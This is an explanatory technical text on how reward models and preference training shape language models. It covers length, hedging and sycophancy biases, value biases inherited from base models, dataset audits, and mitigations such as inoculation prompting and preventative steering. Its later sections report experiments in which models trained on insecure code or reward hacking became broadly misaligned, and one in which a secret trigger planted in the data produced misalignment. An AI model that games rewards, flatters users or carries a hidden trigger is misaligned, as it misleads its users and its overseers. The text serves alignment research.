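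They also describe a result that is hard to explain if post-training only selects a character for the Assistant's replies. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which the user promises to assign one of two tasks by flipping a coin. When heads meant a probability problem and tails meant planning to poison a city's water, the model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had changed the model's predictions about events outside the Assistant's control. The Assistant's preferences might just have affected text outside its own replies, but the model was no longer only predicting what such a user would write.

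More reinforcement learning could change how much a language model relies on the characters and concepts it learned in pretraining. Networks with random starting weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone, with no human examples. Marks and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether post-training adds abilities to language models. In one study, models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their pretraining data. In another, small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

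Marks and colleagues expect that much larger amounts of post-training would give models more opportunity to develop goals that don't belong to any persona. But reusing a persona is an easy way to earn reward as long as a capable and helpful person would also do well at the task. That may no longer hold if, for example, developers train models to run hundreds of factories from sensor readings. Marks and colleagues had the impression that their theory didn't become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they didn't measure this. The experiment by Shi and colleagues can't settle the question either, because their models made only one pass through 47,000 problems.

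Fine-tuning might also narrow an existing concept, which falls between selecting an old concept and building a new one. Suppose a pretrained model has a feature for honesty, and long training on difficult tasks sometimes rewards it for overstating its results. The model might keep the feature but stop activating it for convenient exaggerations. The concept would still come from human writing, but it would no longer be the one the developers intended. A crosscoder could show one honesty feature shared by the base and fine-tuned models and another specific to the base model, without revealing that a single concept had narrowed. To detect the change, researchers would have to track the feature through training and test it on rewarded statements that a person would call dishonest.

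## What reward models treat as a sign of quality

Whether RLHF teaches a language model to overstate its results depends largely on how the reward model scores overstatement. The reward model is also a network trained on an objective, so it can learn a proxy for a good answer, just as an image network can learn to identify huskies by the snow in the picture.

### From a language model to a score

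Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. They remove the last layer, which gives a probability to every possible next token, and replace it with a layer that has a single output. The network reads a request $x$ and an answer $y$, and the new layer turns the representation $h$ at the final token into a score:

$$r(x, y) = w^\top h(x, y) + b$$

The training data are pairs of answers to the same request, one that a person chose, $y_c$, and one that the person rejected, $y_r$. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for analysing paired comparisons, converts the difference between their scores into the probability of that choice. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, give the resulting loss as

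$$L = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Two equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same request. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one request doesn't change the loss, so the loss doesn't determine whether a good answer to a hard question should score higher than a mediocre answer to an easy one. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out that the labels also indicate which answer people preferred but not why. If the chosen answer is longer, more polite and more accurate than the rejected one, a higher weight on any of these three qualities lowers the loss.

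### Why length is so easy to learn

Suppose people chose the longer answer in 70 percent of pairs. A scorer that sees only length does best by giving the longer answer a lead of 0.85, which corresponds to a probability of 0.7. Its average loss is

$$-0.7 \log 0.7 - 0.3 \log 0.3 = 0.611$$

compared with 0.693 for guessing.

Now suppose that in one pair out of ten, one answer is correct and the other is wrong, and people choose the correct one 90 percent of the time. A scorer that recognises only correctness has a loss of 0.325 on those pairs and 0.693 on the rest, for an average of 0.656. Length therefore lowers the loss more than twice as much as correctness does, and it is far easier to measure than whether a proof works. We expect training to pick up length first, as it did with snow in the two-weight model. It could still learn correctness later, because most of the loss remains after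 it has learned length.

Real datasets are less lopsided. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) cites figures showing that the longer answer wins 56 to 63 percent of the time in open preference datasets. Predicting the winner from length alone would then lower the loss by only 0.007 to 0.034, but the signal is still consistent across many pairs. Other style features can work the same way. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) examines five, including the number of paragraphs.

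### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model's scores also depend on the language model it was built from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading open reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 family. They wrote 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half about the best thing and half about the worst. The reward models scored words from dictionaries that psychologists use to study values as answers to these questions. One dictionary separates agency, which concerns a person's own goals ("success", "freedom"), from communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family").

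For questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For questions about the worst thing, both differences reversed. The reversal matters because a model that gave "freedom" a high score in any context would rank it highly for both kinds of question. The differences were medium-sized, at about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

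The ten highest-scoring tokens in Llama-based models included more communion words, such as "love," than agency words, such as "freedom," with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

Christian and colleagues also found differences with a second dictionary, which covers five moral concerns. But the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity were in the same direction for the best thing and the worst thing, so they may reflect how the models score those words in general rather than what the models treat as good.

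The split between agency and communion appears before any preference training. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that the pretrained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to the same kinds of words, and found the same pattern. They also compared instruction-tuned models by treating the difference between two language models as a reward. If RLHF raises a reward while keeping a model close to its starting point $\pi_1$, the ideal result is a model $\pi_2$ for which

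$$\log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)}$$

is proportional to the reward, apart from a constant for each request. So one can ask what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. After weighting each token by how likely the models were to produce it, "Freedom" came out at the top and "Love" at the bottom, apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with size.

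### How much preference data narrows the gap

Public reward models differ in many ways besides their base model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used identical data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork collection, the gap between the two models in agency and communion rankings was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then persisted.

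They also varied the amount of data, using between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second collection. The gap shrank as the number of pairs grew, and about 100,000 pairs removed most of it. But a reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B leaned toward communion even more than Gemma did, and its gap from Llama remained with all 106,000 pairs.

Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models that other developers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs still showed a large gap. Those developers used a method designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text, and it may preserve the model's leanings too. In the controlled runs, Christian and colleagues used LoRA; full fine-tuning might close the gap with fewer pairs. The detailed record of training also relies on a single question about the greatest thing ever.

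The loss itself suggests why so much survives. For the final layer, the gradient from one pair is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = -\big(1 - \sigma(r_c - r_r)\big)\,(h_c - h_r)$$

where $r_c$ and $h_c$ are the score and representation of the chosen answer, and $r_r$ and $h_r$ those of the rejected one. Each update moves $w$ along the difference between the two representations. If neither answer has anything to do with freedom or love, the pair gives little reason to change how the score weighs one against the other. The update also shrinks once the model ranks the pair confidently.

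The final layer is new, so it can't have inherited the leaning, which presumably enters through $h$. For instance, the direction that separates good answers from bad ones might lie closer to "freedom" in Llama's representation and closer to "love" in Gemma's. Christian and colleagues don't establish the mechanism.

Preference labels also contain little information. A choice between two answers contains at most one bit, so 77,000 choices contain less than ten kilobytes. Pretraining uses vastly more text. A preference objective can change which of the language model's concepts affect the score, but it can't specify every value the reward model will apply to a new question.

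The base model often already has the concepts a reward model needs to score answers. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) left the language model unchanged and used an SAE to find 256 directions whose features were active at different rates on good and bad answers. They then trained a small network to score answers from the representation's values along those directions. With Gemma 2 9B, this was the most accurate method compared on a truthfulness test and beat most of the others on two safety tests, while training less than 1 percent as many parameters. All the methods had only about 1,000 labelled examples, which favours a small network. Still, the result shows that much of the information needed to predict preferences is present before preference training.

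### Scoring every possible one-token answer

An earlier study, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), searched more broadly, without a list of words chosen in advance. It had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question about the greatest thing ever. The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma 2.

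The search revealed two more possible proxies. Common tokens tended to score too high, and references to some groups of people, including "Jews" and "Black people", scored too low. Christian and colleagues suggest that the low scores may be a side effect of training for harmlessness. This would make sense if these words often appear in abusive text that people reject. In a small Gemma-based model, the lowest-scoring tokens included "pathologist" as well as "killers", which suggests that the score partly tracks whether a word appears near mentions of death and violence.

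Reward models with similar training also ranked the tokens very differently, so developers can't treat them as interchangeable. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, a 2026 comparison of 27 reward models, reaches a similar conclusion about social bias. Of the five models it examines in depth, the one with the cleanest results on one dataset had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on another.

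### Length bias and its overcorrection

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some select their training data to remove it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works, using four recent reward models and an older one based on a small network called DeBERTa. They had a language model write three answers to each of a set of school mathematics questions: a wrong one, a correct one of similar length (171 words on average), and a much longer version of the correct one (477 words on average). A reward model that judged correctness should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or long.

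The older model chose the correct answer 49.5 percent of the time when that answer was short and 83.7 percent when it was long. It couldn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones and mostly chose the longer text. The four newer models did worse when the correct answer was long. The one from the Allen Institute for AI, for example, chose correctly 81.2 percent of the time when the correct answer was short but only 56.2 percent when it was long. Its developers tried to stop rewarding length, but seem to have produced a model that often scores a wrong answer above a correct but wordy one. Some of the drop might come from errors or padding introduced when the answers were rewritten, although the final answer was supposed to stay the same.

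Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the bias without retraining. They subtracted the average representation of the short correct answers from that of the long ones and scaled the result to length 1, giving a direction $p$. They removed this direction from the representation just before the final layer:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

with $\alpha = 1$ in most tests. If the final layer is linear, this is the same as replacing $w$ with $w - (w^\top p)\,p$. For example, if $w = (3, 2)$ and the second coordinate tracks length, the new weights are $(3, 0)$. The network still represents length, but the score no longer uses that direction.

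The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the correct answer over the wrong one.

| Reward model | Short correct answer | Long correct answer | Long correct answer, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

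The correction closed most of the gap in four of the five models and barely changed the newer models' accuracy on the short answers. When Fein and colleagues removed the directions for length, hedging and answer position together, average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models, fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. They report that the corrected models are no worse than the originals, based on a statistical test that allowed a loss of up to five points, which is as large as the spread among the top five models on the benchmark.

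Each reward model also picked the best of 64 answers to new mathematics questions, which is closer to how developers use these models. The correction raised average accuracy from 62.1 to 62.8 percent, but nearly all of the gain came from the DeBERTa model. Accuracy with each of the other four changed by 0.2 percentage points or less.

### Hedging, agreement and style

Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer made the five reward models rank it above a wrong one less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Hedging also lowered the score when both answers were wrong, even though admitting doubt should help in that case. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version higher on only 0.7 percent of the mathematics questions. Training a language model on such scores would discourage it from expressing doubt.

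Removing the hedging direction almost eliminated the average penalty. Fein and colleagues then tried a related correction on statements of low, medium or high confidence, and measured the correlation between the confidence each model preferred and whether its answer was correct. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39. In Skywork-Llama-8B, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13, although a correction at half strength left it unchanged. In the second model, the direction apparently carried information about correctness, which the full correction removed.

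Sycophancy was harder to correct. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model got right on its own and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models agreed with the suggestion 24 to 63 percent of the time. Removing an "agreement" direction also reduced agreement with users who were right. On mathematics questions that the Allen Institute's model would otherwise have got wrong, its agreement with a correct suggestion fell from 96 to 28 percent. Its agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 76 to 89 percent.

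Removing $p$ may have failed because agreeing with a correct claim and agreeing with a false one look the same along $p$, so removing it can't suppress one and preserve the other. A linear classifier had trouble separating the two kinds of agreement in the reward models' representations, scoring between 0.49 and 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To fix this, a reward model would need to compare the user's claim with the facts and use the result when scoring the response.

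Fein and colleagues also found that reward models' scores correlated with how typical an answer was of a particular language model's writing. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.37 in one case. The researchers interpret this as a bias toward familiar styles. However, all five reward models favoured writing typical of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and answers in that style may simply have been better.

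### How strongly features mark the reward

These tests look at one bias at a time. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, instead estimated how much many features contributed to a score at once. They used 160,800 pairs of conversations that Anthropic had collected to train models to be helpful and harmless. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the conversations for 19 features, including the two intended ones and others such as eloquence and positive sentiment. Revel and colleagues then fitted

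$$r = \alpha_i + \sum_\tau \beta_\tau\, t_\tau + \varepsilon$$

where $t_\tau$ is 1 if the text has feature $\tau$ and 0 if not, $\alpha_i$ is a baseline for each pair, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$, which they call the feature imprint, is the difference in score associated with the feature when the other labelled features stay the same.

In a small reward model trained on these conversations, the imprint of harmlessness was 2.09, compared with $-0.85$ in an earlier model that had not trained on them. The imprint of eloquence was 0.81, down from 1.40 in the earlier model. The training moved the score toward harmlessness, an intended concept, but only partly removed the influence of eloquence, an unintended one.

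The later model still ranked 26 percent of the pairs differently from the people who labelled them, though some of those labels may have been mistakes. On the pairs that both reward models ranked as people had, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label 86 percent of the time when it found a difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. On the pairs that both models ranked the other way, it agreed only 34 percent of the time. But GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models could rely on the same proxy, so their agreement doesn't prove that the people were wrong.

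Revel and colleagues also had another language model rewrite a random 1 percent of the pairs in a different tone while preserving their meaning. The reward model's agreement with people fell from 74 to 71 percent. Changes in how positive the text sounded raised the odds of a new disagreement by 12 to 13 percent.

### When a correlation is not a bias

A reward model's score can rise with length even if the model ignores length. Suppose that in 40 percent of pairs, only the longer answer is complete, and people always choose it. In the other pairs, both answers are complete, and people choose the longer one half the time. The longer answer then wins 70 percent of the time, even though nobody prefers length for its own sake.

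In this case, a scorer that recognises completeness could bring its loss close to 0.416, well below the 0.611 for length. The scorer with the lowest loss gives length no weight, but its scores would still correlate with length. A network that can't recognise completeness will use length instead, and removing length from its score would leave it with no basis for scoring. This is roughly what happened to the DeBERTa model on the mathematics questions.

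On RewardBench 2, the newer models' scores rose with answer length overall (correlations between 0.27 and 0.47), but the same models gave lower scores to long answers on the mathematics questions, so an overall correlation can be misleading. Fein and colleagues cite work suggesting that length bias is more than a spurious correlation, because length is related to how much information an answer contains.

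Researchers can test whether a feature raises an answer's score by having a language model rewrite the answer to change only that feature, but language models tend to change other things too. In an example from *RATE* (2024), texts that begin with a vowel also contain typos. One such text scored $-7.6$. Rewriting it to begin with a consonant raised the score to $-5.6$, as though the opening vowel had lowered it, but the rewrite had also fixed the typos. Rewriting the new version to begin with a vowel again left the score at $-5.6$. Neither rewrite has typos, so comparing the two gives an effect of zero. Across a range of reward models and features, *RATE* reports causal estimates that differ substantially from simple comparisons of texts with and without a feature.

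### Looking inside a reward model

A more direct approach is to build the score from features that people can inspect. Zhang and colleagues fitted an SAE to the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, removed the later layers, and trained a reward model whose score is

$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. Few features are active for any answer, so a person can see which ones contributed to its score. A feature for calculations and programming had a positive weight, and one for harmful advice had a negative weight. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant, the scores of safe answers to risky requests rose and most other scores hardly changed. The model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, so this design doesn't have to make a reward model less accurate.

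GPT-4o named the features, and its names can overstate what the features detect. One example for the feature called "Ethical considerations" is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The feature may respond partly to a polite ending. If so, a positive weight on it could reward an assistant's tone rather than ethical judgment.

The score of an ordinary reward model can also be broken down by layer. The representation $h$ is a sum of contributions from each layer, so multiplying each contribution by $w$ gives its term in the score. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared these terms with the effect of replacing each component's activity with its activity on the rejected answer. Over three pairs of answers per model, the rank correlation between the two measures averaged $-0.256$ in one Skywork model and $-0.027$ in a second reward model, ArmoRM. On one pair, the last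 layers contributed most to the score directly, but replacing their activity had almost no effect. Replacing activity in the first layers had the largest effect, because all the later layers depend on them. Three pairs per model are too few for a general estimate, but they show that the two measures can disagree badly.

Steering results can be just as hard to interpret. Nadaf added directions for several concepts to the Skywork model's representation. The direction for confidence raised the score, and so did the direction for hedging, although the two should be opposites. Both directions may include something else that raises the score, such as features of a normal answer. To check this, researchers would have to compare their effects with those of random directions and with the scores of answers that differ only in how confident they sound.

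## Keeping an unwanted concept out of the learning signal

Developers can remove a bias from a finished reward model, but they can also keep the language model from learning it in the first place. To do that, they have to find out how the preferred answers differ from the rejected ones, decide which differences they don't want the model to learn, remove the incentive to learn them, and check the result. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, applies these steps to a widely used preference dataset. It starts from a formula for how a reward changes a model.

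### How a reward changes the probability of each answer

Reinforcement learning on a language model usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to request $x$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ the same probability after training. Training raises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x, y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

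where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best possible $\pi$, we can follow the derivation in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) and write both terms as a single sum:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

The numerators don't add up to 1 over all answers. Call their total $Z$ and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

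$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Since $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, the best policy is $\pi^*$. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Bhalla and colleagues call this an exponential tilt. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the starting model as a prior and the exponential factor as evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or automatic checks.

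Suppose a model is equally likely to give two accurate answers, one of which flatters the user. The plain answer has a reward of 1 and the flattering one a reward of 2. With $\beta = 1$, their weights are $0.5e$ and $0.5e^2$, so training lowers the plain answer's probability from 50 to 27 percent and raises the flattering answer's from 50 to 73 percent. A weaker penalty makes the shift larger, and with $\beta = 0.5$ the flattering answer reaches 88 percent.

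Bhalla and colleagues then treat the reward as a sum of contributions from separate concepts. If $c_i(x, y)$ is a score for how well the answer satisfies concept $i$, then

$$r(x, y) = \sum_i \log c_i(x, y), \qquad \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} = \frac{1}{Z} \prod_i c_i(x, y)^{1/\beta}$$

In the example, accuracy contributes 1 to both rewards, and flattery contributes another 1 to the second. Subtracting the flattery score makes both rewards 1, and the answers return to 50 percent each.

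But equal rewards only restore the starting model's preferences. If the starting model chose the flattering answer 90 percent of the time, the trained model would still do so after this correction. To reduce that to 50 percent, developers would have to subtract a further 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9) from the flattering answer's reward.

### When concepts overlap

The sum assumes that the concepts are statistically independent. If every flattering answer in the data is also longer, any division of the extra reward between flattery and length fits equally well, so developers can't tell from the data how much to subtract.

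An imprecise flattery score can also remove a trait that developers want. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give a curt answer, a polite one and a flattering one that is also polite. The rewards are 1, 1.5 and 2.5, because politeness is worth 0.5 and flattery 1. Subtracting flattery alone would leave rewards of 1, 1.5 and 1.5, and after training the model would give the curt answer 23 percent of the time and each of the others 38 percent. If the flattery score also counts politeness, it is 0.5 for the polite answer and 1.5 for the flattering one. Subtracting it would make all three rewards 1, so training would no longer encourage politeness.

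### Auditing the Dolci preference data

Developers can look for unwanted concepts before training begins. Bhalla and colleagues audited Dolci, an open dataset from the Allen Institute for AI with about 260,000 pairs of chosen and rejected answers. They fitted an SAE to a version of Llama-3.1-8B after supervised fine-tuning but before preference training. They then grouped features that tend to be active together into 814 clusters, for concepts such as refusals or religious discussion.

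For each pair of answers $i$ and each cluster of features $R_m$, they computed

$$u_{i,m} = \frac{1}{|R_m|} \sum_{g \in R_m} \Big( \mathbf{1}[c_{i,g} > 0.01] - \mathbf{1}[r_{i,g} > 0.01] \Big)$$

where $c_{i,g}$ and $r_{i,g}$ are now the fractions of tokens in the chosen and rejected answers on which feature $g$ is active, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For example, if four features in a cluster of ten pass the 1 percent threshold only in the chosen answer, and one passes it only in the rejected answer, the score is 0.3.

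They sorted the pairs into 512 topics and compared the average score inside each topic with the average outside it. The outside average serves as a baseline because chosen answers may be longer throughout the dataset, which would activate more features of every kind. They also discarded any difference that changed sign between two halves of the data.

If chosen answers contain more refusals than rejected ones, the dataset might be teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests or to refuse harmless ones, which is usually undesirable. To distinguish these cases, Bhalla and colleagues used a second version of the audit, which looks at how the chosen and rejected answers differ for each kind of request.

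They then trained the model on Dolci with DPO and compared its features before and after. The version based on topics explained 90 percent of the variance in how much the clusters changed, and the version based on requests explained 58 percent. Many of the request clusters cover only about 0.1 percent of the data, so their effects are harder to detect. Both tests used requests from Dolci, and the predictions may be less accurate for other requests.

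The audit found several things a developer probably wouldn't want. In some pairs the chosen answer complied with an unsafe request, and after DPO the model refused fewer harmful requests. Other pairs rewarded sycophantic answers to speculative physics questions, fan fiction with questionable content, and knowledge of which benchmark a question came from. The model also learned to add web links to answers on sensitive topics, and it made up almost all of them.

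None of these statistics can determine which differences are unwanted. GPT-5-mini wrote descriptions of the clusters, but Bhalla and colleagues still had to read examples. Deciding whether a difference is unwanted is harder for a concept such as length, which can correlate with completeness.

### Ways to remove the incentive

Once developers have chosen a concept to keep out, they can change the data, the prompt, the model's representation or the reward.

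| Method | What developers do during training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Remove examples or tokens that express the concept | Works poorly when the concept is spread across whole answers or also appears in other data |
| Inoculation prompting | Add a prompt that asks for the concept, and leave it out afterwards | Similar prompts can bring the concept back |
| Preventative steering | Add the concept's direction to the representation, and stop adding it afterwards | The direction may affect other behaviour |
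| Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) | Delete the concept's direction from the representation | The direction may contain wanted content or only part of the concept |
| Reward shaping | Subtract a concept score from the reward | The score may measure wanted concepts too, or only visible signs of the unwanted one |

Reward shaping replaces the reward $r$ with $r' = r - \lambda s_u$, where $s_u$ is the score for the unwanted concept and $\lambda$ is the strength of the correction. The score can be the activation of an SAE feature or the output of a probe. This is the most direct use of the formula for $\pi^*$. A larger $\lambda$ can push the concept below its starting level in the model, while filtering can only stop the data from teaching it.

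### Inoculation prompting

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with correct answers, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model used both Spanish and capitals, even in general conversation. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it for testing, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When they used a prompt about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

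The size of the loss suggests why this works. Suppose a model would answer an English question in Spanish with probability 0.001. The choice of language adds 6.9 to the loss on a Spanish example, which creates strong pressure to change the model. If the prompt raises the probability to 0.95, the choice of language adds only 0.05.

Tan and colleagues tested this explanation by first training a smaller model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". The Bob prompt then worked about as well as an explicit prompt about Spanish, which supports the explanation. But the Alice prompt had a weaker effect, so the method isn't fully predictable even when the model has learned what the prompt means.

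They also used inoculation against emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on insecure code, on reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly), and on unusual tastes such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. All three datasets produced some broad misalignment. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this misalignment in each case, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

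This fits the persona selection model. In the earlier example, one piece of insecure code raised the probability that the Assistant was a saboteur from 2 to 51 percent, because a conscientious programmer would rarely write it. If the prompt asks for malice, and both characters would now write such code half the time, the code gives no evidence about which one the Assistant is, and the probability stays at 2 percent.

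The prompt has to describe the unwanted behaviour accurately. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code with a secret trigger and 6,000 of secure code without it. The model became misaligned when it saw the trigger. A prompt that mentioned bad behaviour in response to "an unusual token" prevented most of this without naming the trigger. A prompt that only called the assistant evil was much less effective.

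Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on answers that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model learned almost all of the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. But in some tests, a prompt brought out more of a trait than the training answers contained, and training then pushed the model away from that trait.

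An inoculated model may still have learned the unwanted trait and associated it with certain prompts, so it may behave well under its usual prompt but not under others. Tan and colleagues could still produce broad misalignment with a system prompt about the security of the model's code. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar problem with an invented word that marks bad behaviour. After later training on risky advice, prompts containing the word increased misalignment, often even when they negated the word.

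### Steering and ablation during training

Preventative steering supplies the concept inside the network by adding a persona vector $v$ to the representation during fine-tuning, so that $\tilde h = h + cv$. Developers stop adding the vector after training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the model then doesn't need to move in that direction to fit the data. For example, suppose the training answers require a component of 3 along a sycophancy vector and the model starts with 1. Adding 2 fits the data without changing the weights, so the component is still 1 when developers remove the vector.

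In practice, the approach can have side effects. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three open models on data that teach either sycophancy or hallucination (confidently making up information). Without steering, the models showed the trait in 89 to 100 percent of cases. The table shows the results at the strongest steering setting, $c = 3$. Attack success is the percentage of harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety test, that the model complied with.

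| Model | Sycophancy at $c = 3$ (%) | Hallucination at $c = 3$ (%) | Attack success with the hallucination vector, $c = 0$ to $c = 3$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8 | 77.3 | 72.3 to 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9 | 94.6 | 61.0 to 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4 | 70.0 | 91.2 to 6.3 |

The hallucination vector changed how often the models refused harmful requests far more than it changed how often they hallucinated. Most of the change in refusals happened at $c \leq 1.25$, where the models still hallucinated more than 96 percent of the time. The vector evidently contains or affects something besides hallucination.

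This side effect improved safety, but part of the improvement may have come from offsetting damage that the fine-tuning itself caused. Without steering, the Llama model trained on hallucination data complied with 61 percent of the harmful requests, compared with 8 percent for the one trained on sycophancy data. Preventative steering may have kept the hallucination data from weakening refusals. If so, the vector also blocked a second unwanted change, which Tang and colleagues had not targeted.

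The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, it raised attack success on HarmBench from 8.2 to 11.9 percent, while compliance with unsafe requests on another test, XSTest, fell from 8.5 to about 6.5 percent. In the larger Qwen model, attack success ended where it started, and compliance on XSTest rose from 42 to 59 percent. Scores for coherence and general knowledge barely reflected any of these effects. Each result comes from a single run, so some of the small changes may be noise. But the drops in attack success with the hallucination vector are large and appear in all three models.

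CAFT removes the concept's direction from the language model's activations during training, whereas preventative steering adds it. CAFT uses the same projection that removed length from the reward models' scores. The later layers receive the same input regardless of the size of the component along $v$, so the loss gives no gradient for changing that component at the layer where the projection is applied, and training has to lower the loss in some other way.

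However, if the network also represents flattery along a second direction, training can strengthen that direction. And if $v$ contains politeness as well as flattery, deleting it removes information the network could have used to learn politeness. Adding a constant vector, as in preventative steering, preserves the differences between inputs. Bhalla and colleagues chose steering over ablation so that they could adjust how much a concept contributes to the reward, and strengthen a concept as well as suppress it.

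They also wrote the idea behind steering and inoculation into DPO's loss. Let $A_u(x, y)$ be the increase in the log probability of an answer when a prompt or a steering vector supplies the unwanted concept $u$. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the loss becomes

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \Delta + \lambda\,[A_u(x, y_c) - A_u(x, y_r)]\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is how much more training has raised the log probability of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one. At the start $\Delta = 0$. Without the extra term, the size of the update is proportional to $1 - \sigma(0) = 0.5$. If the unwanted concept accounts for much of the preference and the extra term is 2, this factor falls to 0.12. Pairs that differ mainly in flattery therefore teach the model little, and other pairs have nearly their usual effect.

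### Traits planted in 5 percent of the data

To test the methods on concepts they knew were in the data, Bhalla and colleagues planted five traits in Dolci, one at a time: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, a refusal to take sides, and a habit of working the word "goblin" into explanations. For each trait, they rewrote about 5 percent of the supervised fine-tuning answers so that they showed it. For 5 percent of the DPO requests, they also created new pairs in which the chosen answer had the trait and the rejected one was neutral.

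This was enough to teach Llama-3.1-8B each trait. Goblins appeared in half of its answers to one set of test questions, which were mostly about reasoning and mathematics. Inoculation prompting, steering and reward shaping during DPO all reduced the traits substantially, though not always equally well.

Token filtering was less reliable for every trait except the goblins. A filter can remove the word "goblin", but overconfidence depends on how a whole answer is written, including the doubts it leaves out. Bhalla and colleagues had planted the traits themselves, so they didn't filter out whole examples in this test, since removing every altered example would have restored the original data.

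These conditions were favourable because the researchers knew which trait to look for and could generate clean examples of it. The directions they computed separated answers with the trait from neutral ones almost perfectly, with F1 scores (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of at least 0.96. Such an accurate detector is unlikely to be available for a bias in real preference data.

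### Correcting real preference data

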